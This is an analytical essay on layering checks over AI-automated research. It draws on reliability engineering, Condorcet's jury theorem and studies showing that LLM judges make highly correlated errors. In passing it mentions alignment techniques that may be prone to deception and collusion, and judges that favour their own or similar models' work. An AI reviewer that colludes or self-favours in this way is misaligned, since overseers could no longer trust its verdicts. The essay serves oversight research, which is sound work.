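Six of the seven techniques are prone to dangerous generalisation. The three that fit easily into current training, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong, have almost the same failure modes. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these three would carry high risk. They recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering because the two share only one failure mode in the table.

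Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and the published paper is inconsistent. The table has a question mark for Scientist AI under capability gains, but in the text they conclude that this is a failure mode. The table shows iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. In the discussion they describe representation engineering as free of the generalisation problem, which contradicts both the table and the detailed analysis. Their October 2025 preprint has the same mismatches.

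These discrepancies affect one of the recommendations. Dung and Mai favour Scientist AI and iterated amplification because they have the fewest failure modes. But iterated amplification has two in the table, the same number as representation engineering, and four if we count the two added in the text. The similarity between the three easy techniques still holds, because none of the discrepancies concerns them.

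Even a consistent table would not give a joint failure rate, because it contains no probabilities and two techniques that share a failure mode may not both fail every time it occurs. If a condition occurs 5% of the time and each technique then fails independently half the time, both fail through that condition 1.25% of the time. If both always fail under that condition, the rate is 5%. Most of the entries also concern ways of training a model, which are not checks on research. The column on judging results is the most relevant here, because reviewers rely on research being easier to judge than to produce.

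### Does stacking help only if failures are independent?

Stacking checks can help even when their failures are not independent. A further check lowers the joint miss rate whenever it catches at least one error that the earlier checks missed, though a perfectly correlated copy of an earlier check would catch none. In the beta-factor example, three checks cut the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.0107 even though they share some failures.

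Knight and Leveson came close to making the literal claim. They wrote that N-version programming "depends for its reliability improvement on the assumption" that the programs fail independently. Their own data show an improvement even though the failures were not independent. A single program failed on 702 of the million inputs on average. Their counts of multiple failures imply that two programs drawn at random both failed on about 13 inputs on average, some 36 times the 0.36 or so that independence would predict. Even so, the second program was right on about 98% of the inputs where the first was wrong.

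Majority voting also improved reliability. In the NASA experiment, the average failure rate was 0.006 for single programs and 0.0002 for systems of three. A University of Washington lecture slide describes the benefit as possibly additive but not multiplicative. That understates the results, because the failure rates fell by large factors, though much smaller ones than if the programs had failed independently.

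A check can be independent of the others and still catch too few errors to be worth adding. If its miss rate is 95%, it removes only 5% of the errors that reach it.

Independence determines how much a stack of checks helps, which can change a decision. Suppose a developer requires a joint miss rate of 0.001 and has checks that each miss 10% of errors. Three checks are enough if the developer assumes independence, but no number of them is enough if beta is 0.1. Such requirements can be very demanding. Knight and Leveson note that for critical systems on commercial aircraft, the American regulator's standard amounts in practice to no more than 10^-9 failures per hour, and they had seen no demonstration that N-version programming could guarantee this.

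Independence also affects which check a developer should add next. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with different failure modes over one that fails less often but whose failures overlap more with those of the other techniques. Suppose the existing check misses 10% of errors. Adding a similar check that also misses 10%, with half of its misses due to a cause that also makes the existing check fail, would lower the joint miss rate to about 5.3%. Adding an independent check that misses 30% would lower it to 3%. The advice has limits, as the earlier example of methods A and B showed.

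### How an added layer can do harm

In the cases so far, adding a check has never raised the joint miss rate, but it can still make the stack worse overall by adding false alarms. If each check flags 5% of sound results, ten checks with independent false alarms reject about 40% of sound work. Overlap between false alarms would reduce this loss, because ten checks that raised exactly the same ones would reject only 5%.

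Additional layers can also weaken the layers that are already there. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear facilities in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), when experts were calling for more guards after the attacks of September 11. He gave three reasons why more guards might produce less security:

- Common-mode error. An added component can introduce a fault that makes all the components fail. One more guard is one more person who might be working with the attackers.
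- Social shirking. Each guard may take less care because others are on duty.
- Overcompensation. An organisation that feels better protected may take greater risks.

All three have plausible counterparts in the checking of research. A new reviewing tool that can edit the shared record of results could corrupt the evidence that every other check relies on. A human reader who knows that five AI reviewers have approved a paper may skim it. And a developer with many checks may let agents do research that it would otherwise consider too risky to automate. These are analogies, and Sagan's evidence concerns human organisations. An AI reviewer given no information about the other checks has no basis for relying on them.

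The product rule leaves out the possibility that adding a check makes the others less effective, and shirking shows this most clearly. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's numerical example, in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that with six guards each one's effectiveness is zero.

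The same numbers can describe reviewers if effectiveness means the share of errors each one catches. A single reviewer misses 25% of errors. With two reviewers, each catches 60%, and both miss 16%. With three, each catches 45%, and all three miss about 17%. With five, the joint miss rate reaches 44%, well above the rate for a single reviewer. The misses are independent throughout, but each reviewer misses more errors as others are added. A developer could therefore establish independence and still get the joint miss rate badly wrong by multiplying the miss rates of reviewers working alone.

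Bunn shows how much the collapse depends on the assumptions. If each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value instead of 15 points, total effectiveness rises above the peak in Sagan's example and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5%, total effectiveness rises to almost 100% and stays there for any realistic number of guards. More colleagues can also make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to be hopelessly outnumbered say they would probably run, and a larger force can have two people present for every critical task. Bunn therefore takes Sagan's argument as a reason to think carefully about how many guards to use, and neither he nor Sagan concludes that more guards don't help.

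Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supports two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Adding guards could make the system less secure because of common-mode error, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation didn't produce a backfire. The simulation shows that these two mechanisms can work as Sagan described, but not how strong they are in any real organisation.

For that, Bunn recommends using data from mock attacks, which American nuclear facilities already have to stage. He adds that guards know when they are being tested, so the exercise may suppress shirking. The same problem arises when a developer measures a human reviewer's miss rate with planted errors. A reviewer who knows that the paper contains errors and that nobody else will look for them may read far more carefully than the last reviewer of a result that has already passed five checks.

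## Condorcet's theorem and checks that vote

When a panel votes, the majority can overrule a reviewer who raises a false alarm, but it can also overrule the only reviewer who noticed a real error. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, addressed this trade-off in a 1785 theorem on how often a majority is right.

### The theorem and why it holds

Condorcet's jury theorem has three premises, which apply as follows to a panel judging a piece of research:

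- There are two possible verdicts, "sound" and "flawed", and one of them is correct.
- Every voter has the same probability p of giving the correct verdict, and p is above one half both for sound and for flawed work.
- The votes are independent given the truth.

If these hold, a panel with more voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches 1 as the panel grows. For k voters it is

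P(majority right) = Σ C(k, v) · p^v · (1 − p)^(k − v), summed over every v above k/2

where C(k, v) is the number of ways to choose which v voters are right. With nine voters who are each right 80% of the time, the probabilities of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes are 6.6%, 17.6%, 30.2%, 30.2% and 13.4%. They add up to 98%, so the panel is wrong a tenth as often as one voter.

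Two voters added to a panel with an odd number of members can change the verdict only if the panel was split by a single vote and both side with the minority. Larger panels do better because such a change is more likely to correct a wrong verdict than to overturn a right one, by a factor of p/(1 − p), which is 4 when p is 0.8. As the panel grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches 1, because p is above one half and, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes is almost certain to be close to p.

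A reviewer can easily satisfy the second premise without catching any errors. If 80% of results are sound, a reviewer that accepts everything is right 80% of the time. Safety depends on whether each reviewer catches more than half of the real errors.

### Nine voters with a shared blind spot

Suppose instead that the nine voters share a blind spot. On 10% of items all nine are wrong, and on the rest each is right 88.9% of the time, independently of the others. Each voter's overall accuracy is still 80%, since 0.9 × 0.889 is about 0.8. A developer who tested the voters one at a time would see no difference from the first panel.

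The majority is now right about 89.9% of the time instead of 98%. It is almost always right on the 90% of items outside the blind spot, so adding voters with the same blind spot can barely improve its accuracy and can't raise it above 90%.

All nine voters are right on 31.2% of items and all nine are wrong on 10%, so a unanimous verdict is right only about 76% of the time, compared with 80% for a single vote. An 8–1 verdict is almost surely right, because any dissent means the item is outside the blind spot.

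Suppose that 800 of 1,000 pieces of research are sound, and that 100 of the 200 flawed ones contain the kind of error that every reviewer misses. The panel unanimously accepts about 277 of the sound results and all 100 of those flawed ones. A result has an 80% chance of being sound before review and a 73% chance after all nine reviewers accept it. Acceptance by a single reviewer would have raised the chance from 80% to 86%.

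### The paradox of unanimity

This is an instance of the paradox of unanimity, in which more agreement beyond some point is weaker evidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues worked it out for police line-ups in *Too good to be true* (2016). They estimated from earlier experiments that a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% if he is innocent. They then assumed that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If half of all suspects are guilty, confidence in guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 52% after thirteen.

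Thirteen witnesses in a row will identify a guilty suspect in about 2 of every 10,000 fair line-ups, compared with about a quarter of biased ones. Biased line-ups are rare, but unanimity is so much more probable under bias that bias becomes the more likely explanation. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

Gunn and colleagues point out that under ancient Jewish law, the Sanhedrin, the high court, acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all 23 judges condemned him. The rule makes statistical sense in their model, though they add that the exact curves are unlikely to be correct because real judges talk to one another.

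Unanimity is a warning only if voters agree more inside the blind spot than outside it. In the nine-voter example, they always agree inside it and are unanimous on only about 35% of items outside it. Suppose instead that each voter has a 10% chance of being right inside the blind spot, with overall accuracy still at 80%. A unanimous verdict is then right about 88% of the time and an 8–1 verdict about 90%, so not every 8–1 verdict is safe.

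The paper's other example is a standard computer test for prime numbers, repeated in sequence. The test accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so 64 repetitions should reduce the chance of an error to at most 2^-128. But a memory fault that flips one bit of the program could make it accept every non-prime. Gunn and colleagues put the probability of such a fault over a month at about 2.6 × 10^-13, which is more than 2^80 times the supposed error rate. Repeating the test more times on the same machine does not reduce this risk.

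### When everyone reads the same evidence

The members of a panel can all be wrong together even if they have no weakness in common. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider a case in which the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Every juror may reason well and still convict. The shared evidence is a common cause of the votes, so the votes are not independent given the truth.

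In their model the truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. The votes are independent once the evidence is fixed. Competence means something different as well: p is now the probability that a juror reads the evidence as an ideal observer would. Let e be the probability that the evidence, read ideally, points to the truth, and let M be the majority probability from Condorcet's formula. If p is the same for all evidence, and e is the same for both possible truths, then

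P(majority right) = e·M + (1 − e)(1 − M)

The second term covers cases in which the majority misreads misleading evidence and is right by luck. If e is 0.9 and p is 0.8, a single juror is right 74% of the time and a majority of nine jurors about 88%. As the panel grows, M approaches 1 and the accuracy approaches e, here 90%, because adding jurors corrects for individual misreadings of the evidence but not for evidence that is itself misleading.

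Dietrich and List show that if a court requires 95% confidence in guilt, and evidence that points to guilt warrants only 90%, even a unanimous jury of ten million can't justify a conviction. Unanimity doesn't lower confidence in this model, but it can't show whether the evidence was misleading, because jurors with the same p agree as readily on misleading evidence as on good evidence.

The distinction matters for AI reviewers because they can miss a flaw either because the evidence doesn't reveal it or because they fail to notice it. If agents describe an experiment incorrectly, even an excellent reviewer may be unable to detect the flaw from the manuscript alone. A panel of a hundred would converge on the best reading of a misleading document. For the 117 agent-written papers described earlier, adding more reviewers of the manuscripts would have helped much less than providing access to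 the experimental files.

The panel might escape the limit if every reviewer added new evidence, not only another interpretation of the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) discusses this case, which is perhaps the only one in which a huge panel could become infallible. Separate experiments would not be enough, though, because one flaw could affect them all. Several doctors may run separate tests for a virus on one patient, but something in the patient's physiology could spoil every test. Likewise, ten reviewers might each rerun an experiment on a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

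### Premises that are easier to defend

Other blind spots lie in the reviewers, most of whom overlook a flaw that is visible in the files. Condorcet's theorem handles this case badly because its premises of independence and competence are hard to justify together. Votes are plausibly independent only if we hold all their common causes fixed, but some of the situations we then consider will be misleading ones in which voters are usually wrong. Voters are plausibly right more than half the time only on average over many situations, and over that range their votes aren't independent.

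Dietrich and Spiekermann (2011), in *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises*, replace both premises. Votes must be independent given the decision problem, their term for the truth together with all the common causes. Voters may be incompetent on some problems, as long as competence of one half plus ε is at least as probable as competence of one half minus ε, for every amount ε. For example, a competence of 60% must be at least as common as one of 40%.

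Under these premises larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a limit that is below 1 unless every problem is easy:

limit = P(competence above ½) + ½ · P(competence exactly ½)

This result is much more useful for AI panels than Condorcet's. It implies that the limit depends on how many kinds of error the typical reviewer can recognise. Making reviewers better at recognising a kind of error that most of them now miss raises the limit, but adding reviewers of the same sort doesn't.

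The new premises are sufficient but not necessary. The nine-voter example violates the competence premise, because competence is zero on 10% of items and never reaches 100% on any, but the majority's accuracy still rises towards 90% as voters join. So if a developer's panel doesn't satisfy this premise, a bigger panel isn't necessarily worse.

### When more voters lower accuracy

A majority vote is right more often than any one voter on problems where each voter is right more than half the time, and less often on problems where each is right less than half the time. Adding voters therefore lowers overall accuracy when the losses on hard problems outweigh the gains on easy ones.

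Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with economists who are right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on difficult ones, with half the problems of each type. One economist is right 74% of the time. The majority of a very large group is right on all the easy problems and none of the difficult ones, or 50% of the time. Accuracy falls slowly as the group grows. The majority of 101 economists is still right about 71% of the time, and it takes thousands of economists to bring the figure close to 50%.

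Even a small panel can do worse than a single reviewer if the blind spot is deeper. Suppose 80% of results are sound and each reviewer judges them correctly 98% of the time, while the other 20% have a subtle flaw that each reviewer catches 30% of the time. One reviewer gives the right verdict on 84.4% of all results, and the majority of nine on about 82%. The overall difference is small, but the majority catches only about 10% of the flawed results, compared with 30% for one reviewer.

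The voting rule causes this problem. If any one of the nine reviewers could reject a result, and their misses were independent for this kind of flaw, they would catch about 96% of the flawed results but also reject about 17% of the sound ones. For errors that most reviewers miss, a developer may do better to accept those false alarms than to use a majority vote.

Human panels can have the same problem. The 522 reviewers mentioned earlier caught about 29% of the major errors on average. If every error were equally hard to catch and reviewers voted independently, a majority vote among nine of them would catch only about 9%. Real errors vary in difficulty, so the true figure would differ, but majority voting is a bad way to combine reviewers who miss most errors.

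Adding members can also make a group less accurate if the new ones are weaker. If a reviewer who is right 90% of the time votes equally with two who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only about 79% of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim that bigger is better fails in all the theorems above once competence differs between voters.

### Opinion leaders

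Voters may also copy an opinion leader. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a standard model in which the leader forms a view but doesn't vote. Each voter adopts the leader's view with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgement. In a review panel, the leader might be an earlier review that every member has read.

When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by ignoring the leader and then judging correctly. This has probability (1 − π)p, where π is the probability that a voter follows the leader and p is the probability that a voter judging alone is right. A large panel can overrule a mistaken leader only if (1 − π)p exceeds one half, so π must be below 1 − 1/(2p). For voters who are right 80% of the time on their own, the threshold is 0.375. If π is above the threshold, a very large panel is right about as often as its leader.

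Adding voters can therefore make a panel less accurate when they follow a poor leader. If the leader is right 60% of the time, and voters who would be right 80% of the time on their own follow it half the time, each vote is right 70% of the time. As the panel grows, its accuracy falls toward 60%.

Karge translates the model into ordinary correlation. If the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation ρ between two voters' correctness is π², because their votes share a source only when both copy the leader. The threshold of π = 0.375 then corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.14.

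### The effective number of votes

How many independent votes is a panel of correlated ones worth? The usual answer compares variances. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that every score has variance p(1 − p), and let ρ be the correlation between any two scores. (This is the phi coefficient again, taken over all items and not only over real errors.) The variance of the sum of k scores has k variance terms and k(k − 1) covariance terms, each covariance being ρ·p(1 − p). Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

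Var(average) = p(1 − p) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

For n independent votes, the variance of the average is p(1 − p)/n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

and this n is the effective number of votes. It equals k if the votes are uncorrelated and 1 if they are all identical. At a correlation of 0.2, nine votes are worth about 3.5 and a hundred are worth 4.8. As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with that correlation is ever worth more than five.

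Any two of the nine voters with a blind spot are both wrong on 11.1% of items, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is therefore about 0.44. The nine votes are equivalent to about 2.0 independent votes, and adding more such voters could not raise this above 2.25.

The figure is a good warning, but it describes only the variance of an average. It doesn't determine how often the majority is right or how often everyone is wrong. An opinion-leader panel with π at two thirds has the same individual accuracy and the same correlation as the blind-spot panel, but it behaves very differently.

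| Nine voters, each right 80% of the time | Effective votes | Majority right | All nine wrong | Majority right in a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9 | 98.0% | 0.00005% | 100% |
| Shared blind spot | 2.0 | 89.9% | 10% | 90% |
| Opinion leader | 2.0 | 81.3% | 1.2% | 80% |

The blind-spot panel's majority vote is right more often than the other panel's, but its members all fail together about eight times as often. A developer who takes a majority vote should therefore prefer the blind-spot panel, while one who lets any reviewer block a result should worry far more about it. Developers can't tell from the effective number of votes which panel they have.

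Correlation between advisers doesn't always make their majority less accurate. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes a panel of three in which all are right 50% of the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and none is right the other 20%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time and the correlation is about 0.52, so the panel is equivalent to only about 1.5 independent votes. Yet its majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% for three independent advisers. The majority is wrong only when all three advisers are wrong, so no correct votes are outvoted.

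### How often independent panels split

If unanimity can be a bad sign, how much disagreement should a developer expect from a healthy panel? Sasahara and colleagues count a panel of at least four as split if there are at least two votes on each side. Writing q for 1 − p, the probability of a split among k independent voters is

P(split) = 1 − q^(k−1)(kp + q) − p^(k−1)(kq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one voter is right and that at most one is wrong. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel still splits, with at least two advisers on each side, on about 61% of questions. As a panel grows, a split becomes nearly certain unless its members are perfect.

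When independent advisers vote and ties are broken at random, votes with at least two dissenters can become more common than correct majorities. This eventually happens as advisers are added, but only if each is less than 80% accurate. The crossover comes at 14 advisers if each is 70% accurate, and at six if each is 60% accurate. A split isn't evidence that voting has failed, although a narrow one should lower confidence. Fourteen advisers with 70% accuracy are right about 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6.

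For nine independent voters who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives a split on about 56% of items, but the blind-spot panel splits on only about 24%. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a dissent deficit and suggest it as a sign of dependence. Developers with an estimate of p could measure it without knowing the right answers. The paper also cites an audit in which nine AI judges amounted to only about two effective votes.

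A shortfall in splits can also arise because some questions are harder than others. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time on every question split, with at least two on each side, on about 95% of questions. If they are instead right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% on the other half, they split on only about 73%, although their average accuracy is the same. Positively correlated advisers can also split more often than independent ones. Sasahara and colleagues give an example of four such advisers who split 40% of the time, compared with 26% if they were independent.

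## How far AI reviewers make the same errors

The examples so far assumed some correlation between checks, but several teams have measured how much real models' errors overlap. The studies with the largest samples mostly gave many models the same short questions, which is a very different task from reviewing a paper.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one from Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions). For every pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

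On HELM, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Almost every pair of models on both leaderboards agreed more often than chance would predict.

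The 60% agreement figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often both are wrong, which is what a developer stacking checks needs to know. When a paper is flawed, "sound" is the only wrong verdict, so two reviewers who both pass it agree automatically.

High agreement doesn't prove that the models have anything in common either, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If one wrong option attracted three quarters of all mistakes and the other two an eighth each, two unrelated models that both erred would pick the same wrong option about 59% of the time.

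The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each factor adds to agreement when the others are held fixed. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the only leaderboard with consistent data on architecture. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed more often, by about 5 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 13.5 on HELM.

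Models from different companies can make nearly the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. If a developer had chosen them as reviewers because they came from different companies, the second model would have added almost no independent check.

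### How CAPA measures similarity

Two accurate models often agree just because both are usually right. If each gets 90% of questions right, they will agree on at least 81% even if their mistakes are unrelated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that removes this effect, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA).

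CAPA builds on an existing measure called error consistency. Error consistency takes the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, and measures how far it exceeds the share expected from their accuracies alone. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it doesn't account for how confident each model was. CAPA corrects both problems in three steps.

The first step is to calculate the observed agreement between two models. Each model assigns a probability to every answer option. For each question, the two models' probabilities for each option are multiplied, and the products are added up. The average of these sums over all questions is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

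The second step is the agreement expected from unrelated models. Let a1 and a2 be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. Unrelated models would both be right with probability a1·a2. They would both be wrong with probability (1 − a1)(1 − a2), and if they spread their mistakes evenly, they would then still agree some of the time:

chance = a1·a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

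The third step divides the excess agreement by the largest excess possible:

CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A CAPA of 0 means two models are no more alike than their accuracies imply, and the maximum is 1. Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 0.8 on average, and every question has four options. Chance agreement is then 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.8, CAPA is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. For two models that average 0.9, the same observed agreement would give a CAPA slightly below zero, because they should agree more often than that by chance.

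CAPA has the same weakness as the chance baseline for the 60% figure. It assumes that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly across the wrong options, so a tempting wrong option raises CAPA even for models with nothing in common.

### Judges, students and more capable models

Goel and colleagues first used CAPA to study AI judges. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style benchmark, and had 39 models answer each one both as multiple choice and in free text. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate the CAPA values and each model's true accuracy.

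Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks are deserved, because a model that resembles an accurate judge tends to be accurate too. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and statistically significant for all nine judges. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

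Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen without favouritism. A judge without an answer key compares an answer with its own beliefs, so it accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. In their data, each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. This is probably the most direct parallel with research review. If the author and the reviewer share a false belief about, say, when a statistical test is valid, the paper will look fine to both.

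The second experiment tested weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's labels. Goel and colleagues paired four small supervisors with three larger students on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when they were less like their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. On average, the students started at 75.1% and gained 7.4 points, overtaking supervisors that had started 4.1 points ahead.

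Part of that gain came from knowledge that only the supervisor had. The trained student correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that the supervisor got right and that the student would have got wrong even if it had been trained on correct answers. A supervisor with the same gaps in knowledge as its student couldn't have helped with those questions.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, both on MMLU-Pro and on a second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. This worries them because people will rely more on AI checkers as models' mistakes become harder to spot, which is also when the checkers' own mistakes may be most similar.

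### Nine judges with two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how overlapping errors affect a panel of AI judges. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In an earlier project, 100 people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. By that standard, each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

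The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 pairs. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns, and their majority vote was right on about 94%. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If they had erred independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about one pair in 25,000. All nine were right on 290 pairs, ten times as many as expected under independence.

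When all nine judges gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Unanimity was therefore far weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges, but it was still useful, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the pairs where at least one judge dissented.

The best single judge was right on 71.8% of the pairs, so the other eight added almost nothing. This alone doesn't prove that the judges' errors were correlated, because weaker judges can outvote the best one even if their errors are independent. Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024) inferred correlation from this kind of result in *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, where a majority vote among models failed to improve the classification of financial news. Kohli's simulation is stronger evidence because it includes each judge's own strengths and weaknesses.

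Kohli tried several ways to improve the panel, with little success:

- Different families. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, by 0.047. The three most similar pairs were all from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective votes to 1.93.
- Better aggregation. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across four datasets, the best of the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.
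- Chain-of-thought, which means having each judge reason in writing before it answers. This raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

The results were similar on two other sets of sentence pairs and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. Effective votes ranged from 1.99 to 2.48, and the best single judge beat the panel on all three.

### Newer judges

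Several of Kohli's judges, such as GPT-4o, are now old models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) repeated the measurement with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, the three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the usual formula, the three judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

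For comparison, five small open models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The frontier models' errors were much more correlated, which is the trend Goel and colleagues had warned about.

The better models would still make fewer joint errors, even though the correlation between their errors is nearly three times as high. With these averages, two of the small models would both be wrong on about 16% of pairs, and two of the three frontier models on only about 5%. But because of the higher correlation, the second frontier model adds little. It would catch only about 40% of the first one's errors, whereas it would catch 92% if their errors were independent.

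Errors were much less correlated between small and frontier models, with an average phi of 0.07. This is partly because phi can't be high when one judge is wrong four times as often as the other. Adding the five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

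### Where the overlap could come from

The most obvious explanation for these shared errors is that developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can learn the same misconceptions. None of these studies tests this directly, because outsiders can't inspect the training data of most leading models. Kim and colleagues found that agreement rose with accuracy even after they accounted for company and architecture. This fits the idea that good models come to represent the data in the same way, including the same mistakes.

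Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, could have a similar effect because it can pass on mistakes along with skills. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to exclude this. That rules out distillation within a company, but a company can also train on a competitor's outputs.

Developers also use similar methods after the initial training, when they reward models for responses that people or other models prefer. In Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis, the rise in similarity was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this stage contributes. To test this, Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so a little reward training doesn't by itself produce the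 overlap seen in frontier models. But they trained only small add-on modules, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from the far heavier training that frontier models receive.

Self-preference is a different kind of cause because it concerns a reviewer and an author instead of two reviewers. Goel and colleagues cite work by Panickssery and others in which language models recognised and favoured their own writing. A reviewer with this bias would be too lenient towards papers by its own model, whether or not it held the same false beliefs. If every reviewer on a panel were a copy of that model, they would all be too lenient towards the same papers.

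Style can't easily explain all of the favouritism that Goel and colleagues found. They calculated similarity from multiple-choice answers, which contain no prose, yet that similarity predicted how judges would mark free text. But models that answer alike may also write alike, so the experiment doesn't fully separate recognition of style from shared mistakes.

Shared errors could also come from the task. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and a separate type of grading system make many of the same errors. The paper lists several possible reasons, including shared training, an overly literal reading of the scoring guide and conventions that the guide never spells out, but its data aren't enough to distinguish between them. If the cause is an unclear guide, even reviewers with completely different training could make the same errors.

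### Hard questions and doubtful answer keys

Better models seem to overlap for reasons beyond the difficulty of the questions they still get wrong. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how often the small models failed on each item, and the average correlation between frontier models on RewardBench hardly changed (0.465 before and 0.467 after).

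Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by difficulty, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed. If this difficulty had been the only thing the judges had in common, the correlation would have been about 0.06 instead of 0.39.

These adjustments measure what is hard for people or for weaker models, so they would miss any items that are hard specifically for strong models. For a developer, the objection matters only when choosing a remedy, because an error that every reviewer finds hard to catch gets through whatever the reason.

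Errors in the answer key are a more serious problem. If the key is wrong, every judge that answers correctly counts as wrong, so the judges seem to share a mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looks at MMLU-Pro questions that 37 models all got wrong. In at least one case, the models agreed because the question was flawed.

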